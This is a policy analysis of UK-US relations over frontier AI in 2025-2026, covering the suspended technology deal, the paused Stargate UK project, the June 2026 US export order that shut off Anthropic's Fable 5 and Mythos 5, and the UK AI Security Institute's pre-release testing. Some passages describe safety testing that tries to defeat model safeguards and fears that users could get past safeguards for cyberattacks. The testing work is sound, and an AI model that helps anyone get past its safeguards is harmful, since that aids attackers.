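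A large part of the money was for ordinary business costs. Microsoft said that $15.5bn of its pledge was capital investment, such as data centres, and that $15.1bn would maintain and grow its British operations (Fortune, 2025). The capital investment is worth about £11bn at the government's exchange rate. Adding everything from CoreWeave, AI Pathfinder and BlackRock brings the identifiable money for data centres to roughly £14bn, less than half of the total. Google's contribution could raise that figure, but Google did not separate buildings from research salaries in its pledge.

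Some of the companies' promises were also firmer than others. Google was opening its data centre in Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire, that week. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had already bought or contracted for the electricity for its planned data centres. "We care about British pounds, not empty tech promises," he told reporters. OpenAI promised only to consider renting some chips.

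Pia Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning of RUSI welcomed the investment but warned that it could put Britain's regulatory power at risk. They could not tell what the companies had received in return, because ministers had avoided discussing AI safety, tax and data protection during the visit. The warning was reasonable, though they had no evidence of a bargain.

### Washington suspends the deal

American officials suspended the deal in the second week of December 2025, less than three months after the signing. British officials confirmed this to the Financial Times, which reported that the Trump administration wanted concessions in areas of trade outside the technology partnership (Business Recorder's *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025)).

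On 16 December Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in trade talks for the deal to resume. His demand closely matched the condition in the signed text. Washington did not have to give notice of withdrawal, because it could argue that Britain had not yet done enough for the deal to begin.

Reports differ on what the Americans wanted. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. TechInformed cites a New York Times report in which two people familiar with the decision said the concerns were food safety and digital regulation. The digital concerns may have included Britain's digital services tax or its online safety law, both subjects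 of long-running trade disputes. Neither report mentions rules for frontier AI developers.

In the suspension, the American government clearly used leverage over Britain. An official publicly named what Washington wanted and withheld cooperation until it got it. Britain lost the prospect of new joint research and regular ministerial meetings, but it kept its access to chips, cloud services and models, and older agreements between the two countries' research funders and AI institutes stayed in force. Washington could impose that penalty with little harm to itself and lift it at any time, which made the threat believable, but the loss was too small to force a major change in British food law.

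The British government responded mildly, saying that it wanted to resume work "as quickly as possible" and that Peter Kyle, the business and trade secretary, had held talks in Washington the week before. Both sides had agreed to continue negotiating in 2026.

Parliamentary answers give an incomplete account of what followed. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the United States had suspended the deal. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not answer yes or no but said he looked forward to "resuming work", which implies that the deal was still suspended (*Trade Agreements* (2026), on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes ministers' answers). By 22 April he was describing discussions about governance and timetables for the joint projects, according to the same website.

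Progress in setting up the deal's ministerial working group is a useful sign of the deal's status. Lentini and Adam had expected the group to meet by mid-March 2026, six months after the signing, but under the deal's text the six months begin only when the deal becomes operative. When an MP asked about progress in setting up the group, the science department replied on 5 June that ministers were still discussing the joint initiatives with the Americans. It did not mention any group or announce that the deal had resumed (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced a formal restart since then, though officials have evidently kept talking.

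### What OpenAI planned in the north-east

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for obtaining the data centres it needs to train and run its models. The American part began with a promise of $500bn. OpenAI announced a British version with Nvidia and Nscale on 16 September 2025. Nscale is a London-based company that builds data centres and rents out the GPUs inside them, a business often called a "neocloud".

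Under the plan, Nvidia would supply the chips, Nscale would install them in British data centres, and OpenAI would rent them to run its models. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) stated that the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. An offtake agreement is a promise to buy what a project produces, in this case computing time, and OpenAI had promised only to explore making one. Developers such as Nscale value these agreements because lenders are more willing to finance a data centre that already has a customer.

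The first 8,000 GPUs would still have been a substantial addition, since Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine, has 5,448 older ones. OpenAI named one site, Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, and expected to use several others. Cobalt Park was part of a new AI Growth Zone.

At another site, in Loughton, Essex, Nscale planned to run 23,040 Nvidia GPUs on 50 megawatts, or about 2.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, OpenAI's first 8,000 GPUs would need about 17 megawatts and the full 31,000 about 67. Cobalt Park has around 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. The first phase could have fitted there if half that capacity was free, but the full project would have needed new buildings or other sites. When OpenAI paused the project, nobody had applied for planning permission to expand data centres at Cobalt Park.

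OpenAI called Stargate UK "sovereign capacity" because its models would run in Britain for customers that care about jurisdiction, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. These customers would have benefited from keeping their data in the country. A British operator would also have controlled the machines, so an American order to a cloud company could not have shut them off.

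Britain would have had much less sovereignty over the models. If Washington had ordered OpenAI to stop serving British customers, Nscale would have kept its servers and could have run an open-weight model on them, but it would have lost the right to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI's announcement did not guarantee the British government continued access. The GPUs were also American, although the processors paired with them used Arm's designs.

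### The pause in April 2026

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing the project. It said "We continue to explore Stargate UK" and that it would go ahead once British regulation and energy prices made a long-term investment worthwhile. The quarter in which it had planned to rent the first GPUs had already ended. Verdict, a business news site, reports that OpenAI never leased any.

OpenAI seems to have meant copyright law when it mentioned regulation. Verdict, citing Politico, reports that the company considered predictable rules, including those on copyright, central to its investment decisions. Ministers had favoured letting AI developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned against the idea, and most respondents to a public consultation opposed a broad copyright exception. In March 2026, a few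 weeks before the pause, the government dropped the proposal without settling on a replacement.

OpenAI's finances may also explain the pause. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) describes the company as reining in ambitious spending plans before selling shares to the public. Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* reports that a month earlier OpenAI had reorganised its Stargate team and decided to rent more servers from big cloud companies instead of building its own data centres. Stargate UK already relied on renting, so the new approach did not rule it out, but a company looking for savings would naturally start with projects it had not yet committed to.

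Bill McCluggage, deputy head of government IT until 2012, thought the concerns about energy and copyright were "real enough" but unlikely to be the full explanation. He told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was probably limiting its risks before a share sale, and might also be pressing the government for clearer support. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because companies face similar copyright disputes and heavier regulation elsewhere in Europe. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more plausible explanations.

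The Conservative peer Lord Holmes complained that the government had left everyone "in limbo" on copyright, and argued that a general AI bill would give investors the clarity they lacked. If he is right, Britain may lose investment by failing to regulate as well as by regulating too much.

Narayan answered OpenAI's criticism indirectly on 21 April. He told MPs that neither energy pricing nor the regulatory environment had changed since the government announced the North East growth zone in September (Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026)). This was a fair description of the law, since the existing copyright rules still applied, but a company that had expected ministers to relax those rules had suffered a setback in March.

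High electricity prices were not new either, so they do not explain on their own why OpenAI's attitude changed, although the company may have examined the costs properly only after the announcement. Its financial position and the prospects for copyright reform did change between September and April, so both are plausible causes.

### How much could regulation have mattered?

Energy costs can be compared with the possible cost of regulation. The business news site Quartz reports that British industrial electricity is among the most expensive in any major economy. Readit, a less established website, puts British electricity costs at more than four times the American level but gives no prices, so the figures below are illustrative and use that ratio.

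Suppose electricity costs 5p a kilowatt-hour at an American site and 20p at a British one. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so the American operator would pay about £44m and the British operator £175m, a difference of £131m. For OpenAI's first 8,000 GPUs, at 2.2 kilowatts each, the difference would be about £23m a year. If each GPU rented for £3 an hour, the extra electricity would cost about 33p an hour, or 11 per cent of the rent.

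An operator might accept such a cost to serve customers that insist on British hosting, but it is a serious disadvantage for a business that can locate almost anywhere. The government has promised help with energy costs in the growth zones, but only from 2027, a year after OpenAI had planned to start. A regulation would have to cost OpenAI about £23m a year at this one site to matter as much as the electricity in the example.

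Few regulations would work that way, because most rules on AI products depend on where the customer is. If OpenAI moved its servers from Tyneside to Norway, it would pay less for electricity but would still have to obey British consumer and data protection law when it sold ChatGPT in Britain. A law requiring safety tests before a model's release in Britain would also apply wherever the servers were. Such rules might make a company less keen to sell in Britain, but they give it little reason to put its servers in one place rather than another.

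Copyright is a partial exception. A country's copyright law applies mainly to copying done on its territory, so a developer has a reason to train its models where the law is more permissive. But OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run its models, and a copyright exception for training matters much less for that. The company might have wanted the option of training there later, or it might have worried that rights holders would sue over models trained abroad but stored on British servers.

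On this evidence, electricity and OpenAI's finances probably mattered more to the pause than regulation did, though copyright may also have contributed. Nothing in OpenAI's public statements suggests that British plans to regulate frontier developers influenced the decision.

### Microsoft leaves Loughton

The power problem was more obvious at Loughton, where Nscale and Microsoft had planned what ministers called Britain's largest AI supercomputer. In April 2026 Verdict reported that its opening had slipped from 2026 to the second quarter of 2027 while Nscale waited for newer Nvidia chips and full planning approval. On 3 October, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the site could not get enough power from the grid.

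Two weeks later Microsoft cancelled its agreement to rent the site. Grid officials had told Nscale that they could not supply adequate power until the 2030s, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Smith had assured reporters in 2025 that Microsoft had secured electricity for its planned data centres, but that may not have covered Loughton, which belonged to Nscale. A company that has bought electricity also still needs a grid connection with enough capacity to deliver it.

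OpenAI's possible 31,000 GPUs and Microsoft's 23,040 would have made up about 54,000 of the "up to 60,000" that Nscale was expected to install in Britain. By October 2026 both customers had stepped back. Nscale told The Telegraph that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power. Its contracts with Microsoft in Texas, Portugal and Norway were still believed to be on track, though Nscale had also had construction problems at another Norwegian site.

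The cancellation came a month after Nscale had filed confidentially to sell shares in New York. The British operator, which ministers had presented as a source of national capability, depended on its biggest customer, Microsoft, for much of its revenue. Even if Nscale controlled every machine at Loughton, it might be unable to pay for them without an American tenant.

OpenAI does not appear to have restarted Stargate UK. When it announced the pause, it was still in talks with Nscale, and in late April Cobalt Park was discussing the capacity with other possible customers. The government had by then designated five growth zones that could attract £28bn of investment, but those at Culham in Oxfordshire and in North Wales still had no private partners, according to Verdict.

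The problems at Cobalt Park and Loughton affect only part of the £31bn. Microsoft's pledge covered much more than one rented site, and Google's Hertfordshire data centre was already finished when ministers announced the package. The growth minister said in November 2026 that data-centre building would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). A reliable total would require each company to report what it had spent in Britain and what it would have spent anyway.

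### A government's pressure and a company's

There is no public evidence that Washington had any role in OpenAI's decision to pause Stargate UK in April. The pause came four months after the December suspension of the technology deal, and the stated reasons were different. Kratsios wanted progress on trade, while OpenAI wanted cheaper energy and more predictable regulation. Washington would also have had a reason to want the project to go ahead, since it was promoting exports of American chips and models.

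A company can still exert pressure of its own by attaching conditions to an investment. OpenAI publicly told the British government that it would build when conditions improved, and ministers had a political interest in seeing the north-east get its data centre. If they had then loosened copyright law to bring OpenAI back, that would have been good evidence that a private company's leverage worked. McCluggage suspected that OpenAI was partly aiming to put pressure on the government. But nearly any company would cite energy and regulation to explain such a decision, whether or not it expected the government to act.

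OpenAI's bargaining position was also weaker than the publicity suggested. It had made no firm commitment that it could threaten to withdraw, and it had never published the value of its investment. It was still negotiating to provide ChatGPT to British public services, and at about the same time it took a new London office at King's Cross with room for more than 500 employees, when it had about 200 in the city. Leaving Britain altogether would have meant losing customers and researchers, so its threat extended only to the data centre.

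Ministers made no public concessions in response. On 28 April Narayan told MPs that investment decisions were "a matter for private companies" and that the government was still working with OpenAI on computing capacity (Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026)).

In March 2026 the government abandoned the copyright exception that AI developers wanted, before OpenAI had committed to any GPUs and while most of the other promised investment was still to come. This timing also suggests that American money did not simply dictate British rules. British musicians, writers and publishers had enough political influence to outweigh the risk of disappointing investors. Campaigners for strict rules on frontier AI may not have such a strong domestic lobby behind them.

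## The American export order on Anthropic's models, June to July 2026

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. British customers lost something they were already using, whereas the Stargate UK pause and the suspension of the technology deal affected things Britain had not yet received. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

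### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied to a smaller group of organisations with some safeguards removed. American officials feared that foreign users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21pm in Washington (10.21pm in London) on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required licences for these users and threatened penalties if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users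 by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The shutdown had taken effect by 9.59pm Washington time, just before 3am in Britain and four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the output of a programmer's script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered normally until 9.57pm, and two minutes later the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8 instead.

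On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and report them, to disclose any malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

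### How export law reached an online service

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation, and BIS does not normally publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered foreigners everywhere, and Just Security calls that breadth unprecedented.

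Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal authorities in it. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, covers military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China but not Britain. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The letter does not specify what the models made possible for military intelligence, or explain why a rule about a few countries justified restrictions on people from all the others.

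Foreign employees come under the "deemed export" rule. If a British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco opens a controlled model's weights, American law treats this as an export to Britain, even though the files never leave California. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the model's security problems.

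The law is much less clear about ordinary customers. An accountant in Leeds who asks Fable 5 a question receives only text, while the weights stay on a server. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. Even the diffusion rule's controls on model weights did not cover remote use.

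The government could defend the order by arguing that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. But this argument would justify controls only on those answers, so a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

Another possible argument concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough access lets someone copy a model's abilities, giving access might amount to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because the deemed export rule excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work back from it to the original code. Legion Legaltech, a legal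 technology company, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

The Commerce Department therefore had a fairly strong case for controlling the model's weights but a weak one for controlling conversations with it. Anthropic obeyed the same evening, so British users lost access as quickly as they would have under a legally sound order.

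Much of the American government's reasoning is still not public. The letter gives no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had described their evidence only verbally. According to a paper from Social Cyber, Washington acted without consulting its NATO allies or the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. There is no public sign that American officials assessed how the order would affect those countries.

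### Who in Britain lost access

Every British user of the two models lost access to them, but there is little evidence of serious harm. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work, but neither article names any of the organisations affected.

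*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) concludes that disruption was minimal, for two reasons. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and a hospital would rarely approve new software and come to depend on it that quickly. Some British organisations may have been using Mythos 5, but Anthropic had given it to only a limited group. The AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, also lost access.

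British businesses appear to have suffered some inconvenience. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*, Chandler (2026) mentions business owners who posted about the disruption, including one founder who had learned not to rely too heavily on AI. Mark Boost of the British cloud company Civo told Chandler that organisations dependent on a single model "may have experienced operational disruption". Boost, who sells an alternative to American clouds, was describing a possibility rather than a known case.

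Most affected firms could have moved to Opus 4.8 or another company's model, though they might have had to test the replacement and check that their contracts and data rules allowed it. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), from the law firm Bristows, warns that firms would probably have to bear the cost of this work themselves. AI companies' standard contracts often let them suspend a service when the law requires it. Many also treat a government order as force majeure, an event that excuses the supplier from performing the contract, while the customer usually still has to pay.

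The order would have done far more damage if it had covered Anthropic's older models, which British firms had been using for longer. It would also have been more serious if OpenAI and Google had received similar letters that weekend, leaving customers without an equally capable American substitute.

### London asks for an exemption

The British government's first response was restrained. A spokesperson told Sky News that ministers were aware of a worldwide pause, "including in the US", and were in contact with Anthropic and the American government (*Anthropic withdraws access to powerful AI model after US government order*, 2026). Narayan, the AI minister, said more bluntly that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain" by a decision taken in another country.

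Over the weekend, Downing Street officials asked people across the American administration for a British exemption. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) quotes a person with knowledge of the talks as saying there were "security issues to consider". A source close to Trump told the Telegraph that Britain had "zero chance". American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the order for everyone than for Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Two weeks later, they relaxed it for everyone.

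The dispute overlapped with the G7 summit in Évian, France, which Prime Minister Keir Starmer attended. The German broadcaster DW reports that Washington rejected Britain's request. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* describes talks with Lutnick about broader access to advanced models for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. But the summit produced nothing conclusive, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

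Britain therefore regained Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else. Pressure from allies may have encouraged Washington to settle quickly, but the letter that ended the controls cited Anthropic's promises. Some observers had expected Britain to do better. Key describes *Europe 2031*, a report that a group of European researchers and investors published that same week. It imagines the United States ranking its allies for access to AI, with Britain in the top group because it belongs to the Five Eyes. The June order did not rank allies in this way.

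### Washington's case

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science council, defended the order as a reluctant last resort. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the security problem, and that Anthropic then refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. If officials sincerely believed this, a temporary halt was a reasonable precaution.

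The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless also sets out a case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), noting that export controls have always reached intangible technology and that frontier models have both civilian and military uses. On this view, a British exemption would have been awkward, because attackers can steal or share a British account as easily as any other, and every other ally would have wanted the same treatment. Social Cyber cites press reports that officials were also worried because Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company with links to China. South Korea is an American ally, so an exemption for allies would not have dealt with that concern.

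Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that other companies' models had similar abilities. Its supporters suspected a political motive because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) explains that Anthropic had refused to let the American military use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge blocked the Pentagon's directive, finding that the government's measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic. The Commerce Department issued the June order, but Hegseth publicly celebrated it, which made the suspicion more credible.

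Under either explanation, Britain was not the target. The order singled out no ally, and Americans lost the models too. No American official is known to have asked Britain to change a policy in return for access. The US government did successfully use leverage over Anthropic, withholding permission to serve foreign customers until the company promised to cooperate on future releases. The order is strong evidence that the United States can cut off Britain's access to a model, and that being an ally does not guarantee an exemption.

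A general restriction can still be used to bargain with particular countries once exemptions are available. If the G7 talks had produced a list of trusted partners, American officials would have decided which countries to include and could have set conditions. Britain was asking for that kind of special treatment in June, and might have had to offer something in return.

### GPT-5.6 and American review before release

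On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI confirmed that it would limit access to its newest models. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI would initially offer its GPT-5.6 series only to a small number of organisations vetted by the American government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the recipients as American companies. OpenAI objected to making this vetting permanent, but saw cooperation as the best route to a wider release.

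This time, British customers kept everything they already had but had to wait for the new models while selected competitors started using them. A delay attracts less attention than a recall and costs the developer less, so Washington could repeat it more easily. The limits on OpenAI suggest that the feud with Anthropic does not fully explain American policy.

Washington had begun to formalise its role ten days before the Anthropic order, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. That earlier order told the national security agencies to create a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that a developer could then volunteer an unreleased model for the government to assess. RUSI notes that American officials would see such a model before any other government or company.

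The executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but a developer that had watched the Fable 5 shutdown might hesitate to refuse a review. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), officials reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. A British company planning to use a future American model therefore has little way to predict whether the review will delay that model. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published legal powers to demand access to models.

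Some foreign access has grown since the order ended. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the administration were continuing Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for cyber defence. Anthropic had said it would add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Commerce Department can still withdraw that access.

### Why British data centres would not have restored access

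When a British company's software uses Claude, it sends Anthropic a request containing the customer's access key, the name of the model and the text to process. Anthropic's system checks the key, finds the model, passes the text to the accelerators that hold the model's weights, and sends back the answer. On 12 June Anthropic stopped accepting requests for Fable 5. Willison's script was still running and its key was still valid, but the model it requested was no longer available.

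These steps work the same way wherever the accelerators are. If Fable 5 had been running in a data centre near London, Anthropic could have refused the same request just as quickly. A British landlord or chip owner could have kept the machines on and used them for other work, but would have had no right to run Fable 5 and probably no usable copy of it. Stargate UK would have had the same weakness.

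Hosting the model in Britain could have strengthened Washington's legal case. The doubts about the June order arise because a user normally receives only answers, while the weights stay where they are. Sending the weights from California to London is much more clearly an export. The controls also covered "in-country transfers", which in American export law include passing a controlled item from one user to another within a foreign country. Anthropic's British host would therefore have needed an American licence to give a copy of the weights to a British hospital.

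To keep running a closed model during such an order, a British organisation would need the weights, the software to serve them and machines that worked without the developer. American law might still forbid the organisation to use the model, but nobody in the United States could switch it off remotely. An American developer would have to agree to hand over the weights, its most valuable product, and Washington would have to allow it. Woodward and Rogoyski's paper *Sovereign by necessity* recommends that Britain concentrate on running frontier AI locally instead of trying to build its own, according to the University of Surrey's summary, *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). Local machines would provide the protection they want only if Britain also controlled a working copy of the model.

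### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models meet that condition, because anyone can download them in advance. US export controls on encryption in the 1990s are an encouraging precedent. They were meant to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but lost their purpose once the software was freely available around the world. The comparison works much better for open-weight models than for closed ones. Bristows points out that it does not work for closed models, since the developer keeps the model and supplies only answers.

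The most capable ones are Chinese. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers them an attractive back-up "for some applications". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated in January 2026 that China was about six months behind the United States.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt. The best models of eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed just over half the steps in the later joint British and American test. If the two tests are comparable, Kimi K3 was roughly as good as the best public models had been a few months earlier. A British firm could accept that gap when summarising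 documents or answering customers, but it would matter more to a security team trying to find flaws before an attacker with a stronger model did.

Organisations would have to prepare this fallback in advance by downloading a model, reserving accelerators, connecting their software and checking that the results were good enough. Few firms will keep expensive machines idle for an emergency, but they could use an open-weight model for routine work all year and American models for harder tasks, which would keep the fallback tested and staff familiar with it.

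Woodward and Rogoyski identify a political weakness in using Chinese open models as a fallback. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of these models, and might ask its allies to do the same. If Britain agreed, the American government would influence both Britain's main supply of AI and its fallback. As a precedent, Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks after the United States imposed sanctions on the company. Copies of the Chinese models already on British machines would still run, but public bodies might not be allowed to use them. European open-weight models, such as those from France's Mistral, would be less exposed to such a ban but are somewhat less capable.

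The cyberattacks documented so far have exploited unpatched software, default passwords and systems left open to the internet, according to the University of Surrey's summary. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a pound spent fixing these weaknesses currently protects critical infrastructure better than a pound spent training an advanced model. Their argument applies less to keeping an open-weight model ready as a fallback, because someone else has already paid to train it.

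They also want Britain to negotiate guarantees of access with the American government, since a supplier's contract cannot override an export order. A guarantee would have helped in June only if it had bound the Commerce Department. The Technology Prosperity Deal created no binding obligations, and Washington suspended it within three months. The department kept the power to reimpose the controls even when it restored access to Fable 5, so a guarantee without a similar exception for national security looks hard to obtain.

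## The dispute over British testing of American models, 2026

The June export order shut every British user out of two models. In September a narrower dispute began over one user, the AI Security Institute, whose staff test American models before they go on sale. Losing that access deprives ministers of their best independent information about the systems they might want to regulate, though it does not interrupt any British company's work.

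### How the institute gets its access

The institute tests what the most advanced models can do and how easily people could misuse them. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a developer or stop a release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute also has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it one would take legislation. It gets access through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Paul Sandle of Reuters that these agreements covered almost every frontier model from a Western company. He said only the United States had the same access.

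Before launching a model, the developer lets the institute's staff use a nearly finished version, usually over a connection to the developer's own servers. The staff set it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record how far it gets. They also try to defeat the safeguards meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. They report any weaknesses to the developer, which can fix them before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can easily end a test by cutting off the institute's access.

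The institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos in April 2026 is a good example of what access yields. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a network. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Success in a simulation also does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. The result was still important because no earlier model had finished the simulation.

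The institute's assessment of Mythos also came from outside Anthropic, the company selling the model. Mythos had set off crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who without the assessment would have had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of how dangerous it was. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

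### June: a loss inferred from the order

On 16 June, after Anthropic had switched off Mythos and Fable, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have said publicly what happened to the institute's access. The institute very likely lost the models, since the shutdown applied to every customer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban extended even to cyber defenders from partner countries.

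According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), its staff were running cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 in July, so the institute had access again by then. The interruption therefore probably lasted no longer than the order, which was in force for less than three weeks. It also came after the pre-release tests, so the institute had already done the work that was hardest to postpone.

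### September: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The American government was meanwhile expanding its own testing. In May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). CNBC later reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government to approve the partners they gave early access. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

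Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group on 1 September. About a week later the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the UK AI Security Institute first, although comparable American bodies had received it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic gave no reason. It said in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access in the United States and abroad.

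The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still collaborating closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and pointed out that it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Officials were more worried in private. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a related fear that only the US government would review frontier models in future, under its unpublished framework.

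Like Britain, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access to the new model, Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 that same week after months of talks.

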